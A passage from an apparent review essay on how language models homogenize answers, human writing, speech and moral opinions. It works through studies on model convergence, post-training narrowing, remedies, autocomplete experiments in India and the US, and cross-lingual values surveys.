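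Time is also a favourable example, because answers about it were among the least varied for the 12 subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and if most people would also choose a river when asked for a metaphor, the models may be reproducing a human favourite. Neither team has human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues collected some from crowd workers, but discarded them all because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

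Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average. All 50 would come from one model if each model had a style entirely its own, while if the models were indistinguishable, the 50 would be like a random sample and include about 22 of the 25 models. This statistic lacks a baseline too, because nobody knows what the number would be for 25 independent human writers.

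Part of the disagreement is about wording. Schaeffer and colleagues criticize Jiang and colleagues' *Artificial Hivemind* for concluding that the remedy must come from training, but a version of that paper with softer wording calls training one component among several. That version also states that the answers to unrelated requests are not a matched baseline.

### Comparisons with people and with the web

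Some studies compare models' answers with people's. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave standard creativity tests to a group of models and to people. The models did well individually, but as a group their answers covered a narrower range than people's. The tests measured only one aspect of creativity, how far answers differ in meaning, using embeddings.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) measured similarity by counting exact matches rather than using embeddings. It gave 105 models 96 prompts for single words, such as "Name a tree", and most models answered each prompt eight times. *Oak* made up 95 percent of the trees named, and *hammer* 95 percent of the tools. When asked to pick any word, models said *serendipity* 46 percent of the time. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80 percent of responses.

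When models don't give the most common answer, they tend to give the same alternative. When a model named a condiment other than *ketchup*, it named *mustard* 91 percent of the time. Someone who consults three chatbots instead of one may therefore get the same answer from all three, or the same answer from two and the usual second choice from the other.

For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models with American students who had listed examples for psychologists about twenty years earlier. On average, the most common answer made up 69 percent of the models' replies but 36 percent of the students' first responses. Only 31 percent of students listed *oak* first. Pooling repeated answers from the same model could exaggerate the gap, so Parikh also counted each model only once in the 14 categories with full human data. By that count, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models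 and 8.9 for the students.

Of the models' votes, 92 percent went to an answer that some student had also given, but the models' top answer matched the students' in only 5 of the 14 categories. For one-word choices, at least, the models' answers are less varied than these students' and do not merely reproduce the students' favourites.

The comparison isn't a matched experiment, because the students were listing as many examples as they could. The students also had much in common with one another. Two thirds of them began their list of countries with the United States, which almost never appeared in the models' answers. A more international group would probably have varied more, which would widen the gap in most categories. Every prompt was also in English. An Indonesian asked to name a tree might think of a banyan or a coconut palm, and the census doesn't show whether models prompted in Indonesian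 would still answer "oak".

One-word choices are also weak evidence about the longer explanations that people usually want from a chatbot. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 models about 155 topics, from democracy to K-pop, using 200 differently worded prompts for each. They split the answers into 70 million single claims, grouped claims that implied each other, and calculated the effective number of distinct claims per topic. Rare claims turn up only in large samples, so the researchers trimmed the samples until each covered about the same proportion of the claims a model could be expected to make.

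The researchers compared the models' answers with the top 40 Google results for each topic. The search results contained an effective 3,110 claims on average, 18.7 percent more than the 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. The researchers consider this gap a minimum because the search results covered less of their possible range than the models' answers did.

Forty web pages have many authors, so one model would probably not match their variety. The comparison is still apt if people who used to read different pages now all ask the same model. It does not show that an individual learns less, since few people read 40 pages. Wright and colleagues also did not check whether the claims were true, and some of the web's extra variety may be mistakes.

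Newer models generally made more varied claims than older ones, except for Qwen's. In the one-word census, however, newer releases from GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen tended to give more conventional answers, while several of Anthropic's latest models gave less conventional ones. These findings are compatible, since a model may mention more facts about trees than its predecessor and still choose an oak when it has to name one.

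For country-specific topics, Wright and colleagues also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia in English and in the local language. In five of eight countries the claims reflected the English version significantly more, and in none did they reflect the local version more. The prompts were in English, which would favour English sources, but most foreigners would also ask in English. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) likewise report in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* that leading models often reduce a large range of valid answers to a small, standard selection.

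### Where in training the variety goes

Parikh's data don't support the simple explanation that models give similar answers because they prefer common words, as translation systems often do. *Potato* is more frequent in English text than *carrot*, but models named it only 4 times in 828 vegetable answers. In most categories, the favourite answer was not the one that is most frequent in English text. The favourite took 63 percent of replies on average, but would have taken 12 percent if models had picked answers in proportion to word frequency.

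Suspicion then falls on post-training. When developers train a model on scores learned from human ratings, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The ideal outcome of that procedure has a simple form:

p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

r(y) is the score of answer y, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that a model is equally likely to compare time to a river or to a thief, and that readers like both equally. If the scoring model happens to rate the river only 0.2 higher and β is 0.1, the odds in favor of the river become e², or about 7.4 to 1, and its share of answers rises from 50 to 88 percent.

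Scoring models do seem to score equally good answers differently. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that automatic scores followed human ratings less closely when answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed about them. Some of that decline is unavoidable, because any score correlates less well with quality when quality hardly varies. But the formula requires only that scoring models have arbitrary preferences between equally good answers, and scores that correlate so weakly with human ratings could easily reflect such preferences.

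However, most of the narrowing may not come from ratings. A few developers publish copies of a model from each stage of training, so Parikh could ask the same 96 questions at every stage. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the most common answer among the 105 models in the census.

| Model | After pre-training | After imitating sample answers | After learning from preferences | After reinforcement learning |
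|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23 | 54 | 58 | 57 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25 | 37 | 43 | 42 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5 | 22 | 19 | 18 |

In all three models, the largest step toward similar answers came when they learned to imitate sample answers, before any training on preferences. Part of that step is learning to answer at all, since a pre-trained model may respond to a question by continuing it. Parikh therefore also examined the probabilities the models gave to the census's most popular answers, about six per category. The pre-trained models already ranked the overall favourite first in 56 to 68 percent of categories, compared with 17 percent by chance. In the largest model, imitation didn't change how often the favourite ranked first, but it gave the favourite a larger share of the probability. Pre-training thus seems to create the preference for favourites such as oak, and post-training makes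 the models choose them almost every time.

How much the answers narrow still depends on what developers do. DeepSeek built V3-0324 and V3.2 on the same pre-trained model but trained them differently afterward. On average, V3.2's answers were about a third as probable as V3-0324's, judged by the other models' answers in the census. Much of this difference arose because V3.2 chose its answers more randomly, and the difference shrank when Parikh asked both models for their most probable answers.

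To find out which ideas disappear on a subject that matters, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, asked eight families of open models for the best solution to climate change. They compared pre-trained and post-trained versions, using 64 wordings of the question and 50 answers to each. Post-training made renewable energy far more prominent, while economic system change, social and political approaches, and nuclear power became less prominent. In the same test on poverty and homelessness, universal basic income became more prominent and landlord reform less so.

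The odds of an answer mentioning renewable energy were almost 45 times as high for the larger post-trained models as for the pre-trained ones. The researchers describe the topic as almost 45 times as likely to appear, but odds are different from probability. If a pre-trained model mentioned renewable energy in 20 percent of answers, the odds would rise from 0.25 to about 11, and the topic would appear in 92 percent of answers. That is a large increase, but less than fivefold.

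The post-trained models also gave more concise answers, which have less room for a second or third solution. That could explain some of the decline in minor topics, but not the rise of renewable energy. Comparing topic counts with those of pre-trained models shows that training changed the emphasis, but not whether it made the answers worse, since some ideas may deserve less attention than a pre-trained model gives them.

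### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to choose words more randomly. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which discards words whose probability is far below that of the most likely one. This allows a high temperature without producing gibberish. Min-p reduced the most extreme repetition but left most answers similar. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the test is weak evidence about other methods, because a reanalysis of the original human evaluations of min-p had found no gain in diversity over ordinary sampling.

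They instead tried rewording the request, telling models to avoid clichés, draw on an unexpected subject, or write as a poet known for startling images. With the poet instruction, the number of independent directions in which the embeddings varied rose from 13.8 to 44.8, by one estimate. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48 percent to about 34 percent, but the share of answers that the classifier couldn't sort roughly doubled. Rewording clearly changes the embeddings, but it is uncertain whether it produces many more ideas.

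Asking models for something unusual can also produce a new favourite answer. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, they named 12 different fruits, compared with 4 when asked simply for a fruit. But durian made up 44 percent of the answers and rambutan 34 percent. *IDEAFix* (2026), a study of prompts meant to help models escape conventional ideas, reports a similar result for design problems. Better prompts made individual proposals more novel, but the models' proposals still resembled one another and leaned strongly towards digital technology.

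Naming a culture in the prompt has a similar drawback. It can increase the differences between countries while reducing each country to a single stock image. Chang, Qu and Li (2026), in *Metaphors We Compute By*, asked Gemini 3 Flash for metaphors grounded in five countries' cultures, 20 for each concept, and told it to avoid stereotypes. For death in India, 17 of the 20 used the same image, rooted in Hindu philosophy, of a clay pot that shatters so that the air inside rejoins the sky. The metaphors for death were much more varied when the prompt named no country. But leaving the country out isn't neutral. For time and death, the metaphors produced this way were closer to the American ones than to the Indian or Brazilian ones, though for success they were closer to the Japanese ones.

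Giving a model outside material makes its answers more varied than telling it to vary them does. Wright and colleagues found that when models first retrieved passages from web pages, the effective number of claims rose by about 657, from an average of 940. The gain was larger for countries about which the search found more varied pages, and the researchers searched from the United States. The gain would shrink if models wrote more of the web. Smaller models made more varied claims than larger ones, perhaps because large models memorize standard accounts more thoroughly, but few users would accept a weaker model to get more variety.

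Peter and colleagues got somewhat broader answers about climate solutions by having models brainstorm first. Answers from ClimateGPT, a specialized model, stayed closest to the range of the pre-trained models' answers, though they too neglected alternative economic systems.

Developers could instead train models for variety as well as quality. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) introduces Darling, a reinforcement learning method that rewards both. The paper reports that Darling preserves variety where earlier methods often lost it, across several model families and on tasks with and without checkable answers.

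A simplified example shows why such a reward could work. Suppose a model writes eight equally good metaphors for time, seven about rivers and one about a thief. A reward for quality alone gives them all the same score. If the trainer multiplies each score by the fraction of the other seven answers that express a different idea, each river metaphor gets one seventh of its original score and the thief metaphor gets its full score. Training then favours the thief metaphor until it is no longer rare.

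The effect of rewarding a model for varied answers depends on how the trainer decides that two answers differ. A crude embedding measure might reward odd phrasing or a change in length. A classifier that treats *gotong royong* as another word for cooperation would not reward a model for using the Indonesian concept, however rare it had become.

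## Writing and speaking with a model's help

The similarity of models' answers matters more if it spreads to people's own writing. Gmail, Google Docs, and the Chrome and Edge browsers offer to complete sentences as people type, and many people ask a chatbot to polish a finished draft. This influence is harder to notice than the similarity between two chatbots' answers, because nobody can compare a letter with what its writer would have written without the suggestions.

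### How a suggestion alters a text

Suppose an Indonesian is writing in English to a colleague abroad and has typed "On Sunday my neighbours and I". Before she has decided how to describe the *gotong royong*, the program suggests "volunteered to clean up our local park" in grey letters. She can accept this with one keystroke, or keep typing and describe the event in her own words. If she accepts, she has described her neighbours as volunteers. The program's input now includes "volunteered", so its next suggestion is more likely to be about giving back to the community than about who stayed at home and why.

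Even a suggestion that most people ignore can make a group's writing more alike. Suppose ten phrases are equally common, so two writers choose the same one 10 percent of the time. A program suggests one of these phrases to everyone, a quarter of the writers accept it, and the rest choose as before. That phrase's share rises to 32.5 percent, each of the others falls to 7.5 percent, and two writers choose the same phrase almost 16 percent of the time.

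### An experiment in India and the United States

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 lifelong residents of India and 58 of the United States through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each participant wrote four texts in English of at least 50 words. Three were about a favourite food, a favourite public figure and a favourite festival or holiday, and the fourth was an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The email was meant to bring out values that people express without naming them.

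The researchers randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to receive suggestions from GPT-4o, while the rest wrote alone. Suggestions of up to ten words appeared in grey when the writer paused. The model received the topic but not the writer's country. For the Indians, the first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. It adapted once a writer had typed enough to reveal an Indian context.

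The participants saw 12,015 suggestions and accepted 1,476, or 12.3 percent. The average acceptance rate per text was higher, at 25 percent for the Indians and 19 percent for the Americans. The overall rate is lower because writers who ignore most suggestions see many more of them and so count for more in it. Since one keystroke could add several words, the model supplied 53 percent of the characters in the Indians' texts and 42 percent in the Americans'.

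Indian and American texts on the same topic became more alike when writers received a model's suggestions, with average cosine similarity rising from 0.48 to 0.54. Texts from the same country also became more alike, but by less. A classifier correctly identified the writer's country for 90.6 percent of unassisted texts and 83.5 percent of assisted ones. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent; always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55 percent of the time.

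Agarwal and colleagues compared assisted writers from each country with unassisted writers from the other. Suggestions brought the Indians 0.22 standard deviations closer to the Americans' natural style, and the Americans 0.12 closer to the Indians'. Both groups seem to have moved towards the model's own style, which was nearer to American habits. The evidence that it was nearer is thin. The researchers did not test whether 0.22 and 0.12 differ by more than chance, and their significance tests treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent although only 118 people wrote them. The Indians also used more of the model's text, which would move them further whatever its style.

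Grammatical errors fell by about the same amount in both groups, so better grammar does not explain the convergence. Vocabulary changed more. Without suggestions, Indian texts had a lower type-token ratio (distinct words divided by total words) than American ones, but with suggestions the difference disappeared. The vocabulary of individual Indian texts therefore became more varied, while the two groups became harder to tell apart.

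### What happened to Diwali

One Indian who wrote without a model's suggestions described Diwali, the festival of lights, as a time to worship the goddess Lakshmi with the family, light earthen lamps and honour cows. Another, who had suggestions, wrote about lights and sweets, new clothes, gifts and "happiness and warmth". In describing biryani, a spiced rice dish, an unassisted writer specified the Malabar style, made with nutmeg and served with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. An assisted writer praised its "rich flavors and spices". Much of the wording in the assisted descriptions would suit almost any festival or dish, though nothing in them is false.

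This resembles neutralization, the translation error that turns *gotong royong* into "cooperation". But the contrast is less clear than Agarwal and colleagues suggest. They write that the assisted texts lacked details such as firecrackers and regional kinds of biryani, yet their assisted examples mention fireworks, oil lamps and Hyderabadi biryani.

The suggestions had no clear effect on which foods and festivals people chose. Three of the 36 assisted Indians named sushi as their favourite food, compared with none of the 24 who wrote alone, but chance would put all three in the larger group about a fifth of the time. Christmas was the favourite festival of 13.9 percent with suggestions and 12.5 percent without. Indian public figures made up 44 percent of choices with suggestions and 54 percent without, but the sample was again too small to be conclusive, as the researchers acknowledge. None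 of the assisted Indians ended up writing about the first celebrity the model offered.

The experiment therefore shows that the model's help changed the content of the texts as well as their style, but not that it changed the writers' concepts. Different people wrote the assisted and unassisted texts, for two dollars each, and someone who accepted "sweets" to reach 50 words may still worship Lakshmi at Diwali. Readers abroad who have never seen Diwali form their concept of it partly from descriptions like these, so their concept will be less detailed. For Indians' own concept to lose detail too, such texts would have to displace other accounts in what they read, hear and teach their children, which a single writing session can't test.

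### Stories and arguments

Two earlier experiments, neither about culture, help show where the similarity comes from. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, some could request up to five, and the rest worked alone. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning which writers could request ideas. Access to up to five ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1 percent and usefulness ratings (roughly, fitness for publication) by 9.0 percent. People who had scored low on a creativity test gained most, and the highest scorers gained almost nothing.

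The assisted stories were also more alike than the unassisted ones. On a scale of 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the others in its group was 0.87 points higher when writers could request one idea and 0.72 points higher when they could request five. These increases are small, but the unassisted stories' similarity scores spanned only 8.1 points. Offering five ideas instead of one did little to restore variety, as one would expect if the model's ideas were much alike.

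Liu and Shu found that a common correction reverses a real effect in these stories. Without the correction, stories by writers offered one idea were more alike than the unassisted ones under three embedding programs. After Liu and Shu subtracted the average embedding and rescaled the remainder to a length of 1, those stories looked 0.23 to 0.39 standard deviations less alike than the unassisted ones.

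The rescaling distorts the comparison. Suppose that after the subtraction, two unassisted stories are each 1 from the centre, at right angles to each other, so they are 1.41 apart. Two assisted stories are each 0.2 from the centre, on opposite sides, so they are 0.4 apart. Rescaling moves the assisted stories to a distance of 1 from the centre, which puts them 2 apart, while the unassisted stories stay 1.41 apart. The assisted stories were in fact closer to the centre, and the original effect returned when Liu and Shu left out the rescaling. The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain because the assisted stories were 10 to 17 percent longer. Controlling for length reduced the effect under DeBERTa to 0.21 standard deviations, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

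In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) had people write argumentative essays alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. InstructGPT made different people's essays more alike and GPT-3 did not, which fits the evidence that post-training narrows models' answers. Most of the effect came from the text that InstructGPT contributed. The text that people wrote themselves did not become more alike, though a suggestion such as "volunteered" may still steer what a writer says next.

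### When a model edits the draft

Someone who asks a model to revise a draft gives up more control than someone who accepts a phrase at a time. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars that date from 2021, before ChatGPT. Each essay came with an expert's comments and the student's own revision. The researchers gave the drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from revising the essay generally to correcting only its grammar.

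The students' revisions moved the essays' embeddings a short way and in different directions. The models' revisions moved them much further and mostly in the same direction, even when the models were told to make minimal edits. The researchers found that the essays also became less diverse, which a shift shared by all of them would not cause by itself.

One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready. Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. The model kept the student's conclusion but reversed the comparison that supported it. In another essay, Gemini removed a reference to the film *Back to the Future*. The researchers picked these examples to illustrate the problem, and all three models were the smaller, cheaper kind. Still, many people would accept a grammar correction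 without rereading the argument.

Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini. Neutral essays were nearly 70 percent more common among heavy users of the model. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants chose how much to use the model, and people without a firm view may be the most likely to let it write for them. Heavy users were also more likely to say that the essay was not in their own voice. These findings do not show whether their opinions changed.

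The researchers' evidence from peer review bears more directly on concepts. An earlier analysis had classified 21 percent of the reviews for a leading machine-learning conference in 2026 as written or heavily edited by models. Compared with human reviews, these put less weight on a paper's clarity and significance and more on whether others could reproduce and scale up the work. They also gave scores about a point higher. If reviewers adopt those priorities, the field's idea of a good paper will change along with its prose. However, reviewers who delegate the task to models may already have had different priorities or less time.

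### Whole bodies of text

Experiments show what models can do to a text, but not how much ordinary writing has changed. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) reports that rewriting by a model reduced the variance of writing complexity by 21 to 50 percent. The study covers more than 880,000 texts, but these percentages come from a much smaller experiment in which GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrote 1,000 research abstracts and 1,000 Reddit stories, all from before ChatGPT. In the main results, which cover twelve combinations of model, instruction and type of text, the variance fell significantly in ten, fell by an amount that could be chance in one, and rose in one.

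The complexity score averages five measures, several of which depend on a text's length. A 100-word text might contain 70 different words, a type-token ratio of 0.70. A 400-word text by the same person might contain 200, a ratio of 0.50, because common words recur. If a model rewrites both as 200-word texts, the ratios will converge even if the writer's vocabulary stays the same. Sourati and colleagues excluded Reddit stories of under 200 words, but they describe no further control for length in their main text or methods.

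Rewriting with a model changes a text's length. In *CLEAR* (2025), a study of models rewriting arguments, the average text shrank from about 2,116 characters to 1,779. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) found that lexical diversity tended to rise more in texts that the model shortened more. Part of the fall in variance could therefore come from texts converging in length. Measuring only the first 150 words of every text would show how much.

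Sourati and colleagues conclude that rewriting preserves meaning, mainly because 87 percent of the cosine similarity scores between originals and rewrites exceeded 0.95. Four of them also read 20 pairs and rated nearly all as very similar. High cosine similarity is weak evidence of preserved meaning, since swapping "perks" and "cons" in one sentence would change what it means but hardly change the embedding of a whole essay.

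Most of the 880,000 texts were used to track changes over time. After ChatGPT's release, variance declined in computer-science abstracts, Reddit stories and local American news, though in the abstracts it had been falling since 2018. The share of texts that a detector classed as machine-written helped predict later variance in the abstracts and the stories, but not in the news. The Reddit prediction used the previous 20 months of both series, which meant estimating many coefficients from only 83 months of data.

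Rewriting by a model also obscures authors' traits. Classifiers trained on original texts to guess authors' age, gender or political party did worse on rewritten ones, and more often mistook Republicans for Democrats. Some of that loss may reflect the classifiers' unfamiliarity with rewritten prose. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) is more relevant to cultural difference. It found that rewriting weakened the traces of authors' native languages in English research abstracts more than those traces had weakened from the years before language models to the years after their arrival. The researchers call the effect of rewriting an upper bound, because many authors don't use a model and others use one only for parts of an abstract.

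*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against lasting convergence. It analysed the full text of 14,262 papers from a conference on human–computer interaction, from 1982 to 2026. The papers became harder to read, but their vocabulary grew more varied, even on measures designed to be stable across text lengths. A text can gain variety and still become more generic, as *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found when models rewrote personal narratives. The CHI study also found that the amount of phrasing shared between papers began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT, but was back at its historical level by 2026. The study covers a single academic conference, whose authors probably know more than most people about how models write.

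### From the screen into speech

A scientist can paste "delve" into a paper without adopting the word, so unscripted speech is a better test of whether people absorb a model's language. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for words like "delve" in podcasts. The July 2026 version of their study covers 824,634 episodes that passed a filter for spontaneous conversation.

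To identify the words that ChatGPT favours, the researchers had OpenAI's models edit human texts and noted which words became more common. They then estimated how often podcasters would have used each word without ChatGPT, using a synthetic control. This is a weighted mixture of words that ChatGPT doesn't favour, chosen to match that word's trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44 percent more science and technology episodes than its control predicted, with a 95 percent interval from 22 to 63. The increase was about 30 percent in education and business podcasts, and there was none in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them by clearly more than chance would explain.

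The podcasts don't show whether speakers picked up the words from a chatbot, from articles that a chatbot had helped to write, or from each other. An experiment with 496 native English speakers tested whether people pick up words directly from a chatbot. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

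People pick up words from human partners to a similar degree, as Yakura and colleagues point out. But a popular chatbot can influence millions of people in the same direction, while a friend who says "mug" influences only a few. The experiment measured the effect after minutes rather than months. It also tested words for the same object, and someone who switches from "cup" to "mug" hasn't gained or lost a concept. A comparable test for concepts could have the chatbot describe a *gotong royong* as volunteering, then later ask participants whether a neighbour who stayed at home had let anyone down.

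### Help for second-language writers

Scientists in countries where fewer people speak English well have taken up language models fastest. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) estimated the share of machine-generated sentences in biomedical papers. After ChatGPT's release, that share rose by about two percentage points more in non-English-speaking countries than in English-speaking ones, and it rose most where English proficiency was lowest. This shows demand for the models but doesn't show that they help, though people who have the most trouble writing English presumably have good reasons for using them.

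Agarwal and colleagues directly measured one benefit, faster writing. Suggestions cut the Indians' average time per text from 278 seconds to 180, and the Americans' from 232 to 161, so the Indians' disadvantage shrank from 46 seconds to 19. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the Americans benefited more, because the Indians gained less speed per accepted suggestion and edited suggestions in more of their texts. But the difference in editing, 63.5 against 59.4 percent of texts, is well within sampling error, and writers care about the total time saved, not the gain per suggestion. The Indians saved more time in total.

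Writing in a second language can also obscure cultural differences, even without a model. According to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), non-native writers of English use a narrower range of words and sentence structures than native writers, which leads detectors to mistake their essays for machine-written text. A model may help an Indonesian writer explain in English what she would otherwise leave out, depending on whether she or the model chooses the content. If she asks it to put her own account of *gotong royong* into good English, the result could preserve more of that account than she could alone, whereas autocomplete may replace her account before she has written it.

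What benefits each writer can still leave readers as a group worse off, as Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) show with a mathematical model in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*. In the model, writers gain clarity and apparent fluency by conforming to a shared style, but have no reason to consider how their distinctiveness benefits others. They may therefore conform more than would be best for everyone, including themselves.

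### Avoiding the model's style

Writers and speakers eventually stop adopting a model's style. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) found that "delve" and "intricate" became less frequent in research abstracts after spring 2024, when researchers publicly identified them as signs of ChatGPT. In podcasts, the frequency of "delve" eventually fell 15 percent below its synthetic control in science and technology, and 35 percent below it in a sample across all subjects.

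One natural explanation is that people deliberately avoid "delve". Another is that people who learned the word from one model may have unlearned it from the next, since OpenAI's newer models use it much less and tend to remove it when they edit a text. The podcast figures can't distinguish between these explanations, but the second would be further evidence of the models' influence.

People who drop one notorious word also tend to keep the rest of the style. In podcasts, "underscore" became rarer, but "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed common. In research papers, "underscore" kept rising in 2025 while "delve" declined, according to *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026). Such words also increasingly appear together. In the biomedical papers studied in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025), the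 correlation between the use of "underscore" and "pivotal" rose from 0.03 in 2022 to 0.45 in 2024.

Yakura and colleagues warn that people may come to associate words such as "delve" with low skill or uncritical use of AI. A second-language writer who learned "delve" from a textbook could then face suspicion for using it correctly.

### New differences

The model by Thejaswi and colleagues also shows when a shared assistant would leave differences between writers intact. It represents a writer's style as a set of probabilities for words and constructions. If r is the style a writer prefers, q is the assistant's style, and λ is the pressure to conform, from 0 to 1, the writer's style settles at:

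p = (1 − λ)r + λq

Suppose one Indonesian writer wants to use *gotong royong* untranslated in 60 percent of the places where it fits, another wants to in 20 percent, and the assistant never does. If λ, the weight of the assistant's usage, is 0.5, the writers end up using the term in 30 and 10 percent of those places. The gap between them halves, and each uses the term half as often as they would like. The gap closes completely only if λ reaches 1. Assistants that adapt to each user can preserve more of the difference.

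However, the preferences in this model never change, whereas real people invent things. Alberto Acerbi, who studies cultural evolution, argues that cultures keep producing new differences. Young people coin slang partly to sound unlike their parents, and the retreat from "delve" may be another example. *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* found that after the open model Stable Diffusion came out, creators who used image generators contributed new ideas faster than those who didn't.

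A simple calculation shows how far invention can offset conformity. Suppose that every year each writer moves a fraction c of the way towards a common norm, while independent invention adds an amount s² to the variance between writers. The variance then settles where the two balance:

V = s² / (1 − (1 − c)²)

If c is 0.1, V is about 5.3 times s². If assistants raise c to 0.2, V falls to about 2.8 times s². Acerbi's argument holds in that variety never disappears, but only a little over half of it remains. To restore the old level, people would have to produce nearly twice as much new variance each year.

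New differences also don't replace the particular ones that were lost. Young Indonesians may coin a dozen terms for what goes on in a group chat, and a measure of variance would count them all. But a newcomer to the neighbourhood wouldn't learn from any of those terms that people expect her on Sunday because they helped her move in.

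## Moral judgments and opinions across languages

People's opinions could become more alike even if their vocabulary stayed just as varied. Language models could cause this only if they gave much the same moral answers in every language and people moved towards those answers. An Indonesian and a Dane would not come to agree more if both ignored a model's identical answers, or if a persuasive model gave each of them a typical local view. Researchers have tested the two conditions separately.

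### Giving models a values survey

The World Values Survey asks representative samples of people in dozens of countries about religion, family, politics and morals. In *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's models questions from the survey in six languages, whereas earlier work by Santurkar and colleagues examined models' opinions only in English. They placed the answers on a two-dimensional map of values and measured their distance from the people of each country. ChatGPT's Indonesian answers were 0.29 from Indonesians and 0.01 from English speakers. Across the five languages other than English, its answers were on average 0.39 from local people and 0.10 from English speakers. GPT-4's answers were closer to local people (0.31), but still much closer to English speakers (0.08). The pattern was weaker in a test of political views, where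 ChatGPT's answers in Indonesian and Hindi were closer to local results than to those of English speakers.

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, made a much wider comparison, covering the countries in the World Values Survey and the similar European Values Study. They used 13 questions that appear in both surveys. Each question names an action, such as divorce, cheating on taxes or political violence, and asks how far it can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They also cite several studies, including one by Durmus and colleagues (2023), that found only weak agreement between models and human moral judgments.

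The researchers put these questions to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, in the languages the surveys had used in each country. They asked each question ten times per language and averaged the answers. For countries with several survey languages, they weighted each by its share of the questionnaires.

The answers varied by language, though not in a way that followed language families. They matched local opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. To see whether the model preserved the differences between countries, the researchers calculated the distance between each pair of countries twice, once from people's answers and once from the model's:

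d(a, b) = √( (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² )

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two countries' average answers to question i, and n is the number of questions with answers for both. WEIRD countries (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) were generally closer to the rest of the world in the model's answers than in the surveys. Distances between countries within each group tended to rise slightly, except between countries that share a language.

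Most of the convergence between the two groups came from five questions, on homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex. Because the formula squares the differences, a few large ones can dominate the result. If two countries differ by 5 points on each of these five questions and by 1 point on the other eight, the distance between them is 3.2. If the model's answers reduce the five large gaps to 2 points and leave the other eight unchanged, the distance falls to about 1.5.

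Some of the convergence comes from the method, which uses a single set of model answers for each language. Interviewers in Kenya used English for 86 percent of their questionnaires, so the model's answers for Kenya are mostly its English ones and are bound to be close to its answers for Britain. This is partly realistic, because a Kenyan who writes to a chatbot in English without mentioning Kenya may well get the same answer as a Briton. But this similarity doesn't show that the model gives Western answers in Indonesian or Thai. Repeating the analysis with only one country per language would show how much of the convergence remains.

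The model had to reply with only a number, so reasoning written out in English can't explain the convergence. English in its internal states might still have contributed.

### Strict, permissive and erratic answers

Vicario and colleagues sorted the 13 questions into four groups. One group covers wrongly claiming benefits, dodging fares, cheating on taxes and taking bribes. The model's answers were against all of these almost everywhere, and were stricter than people's answers in most countries. This makes countries look alike but not Western, because people in many WEIRD countries are also more lenient than the model.

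On the five personal questions, the model's answers clustered around values typical of WEIRD countries, but the paper contradicts itself about whether this makes the model more restrictive or more permissive than people in other countries. The results section describes it as more restrictive. The discussion section, however, notes that people in WEIRD countries are more accepting of these behaviours, so answers close to theirs should be more permissive than opinion elsewhere.

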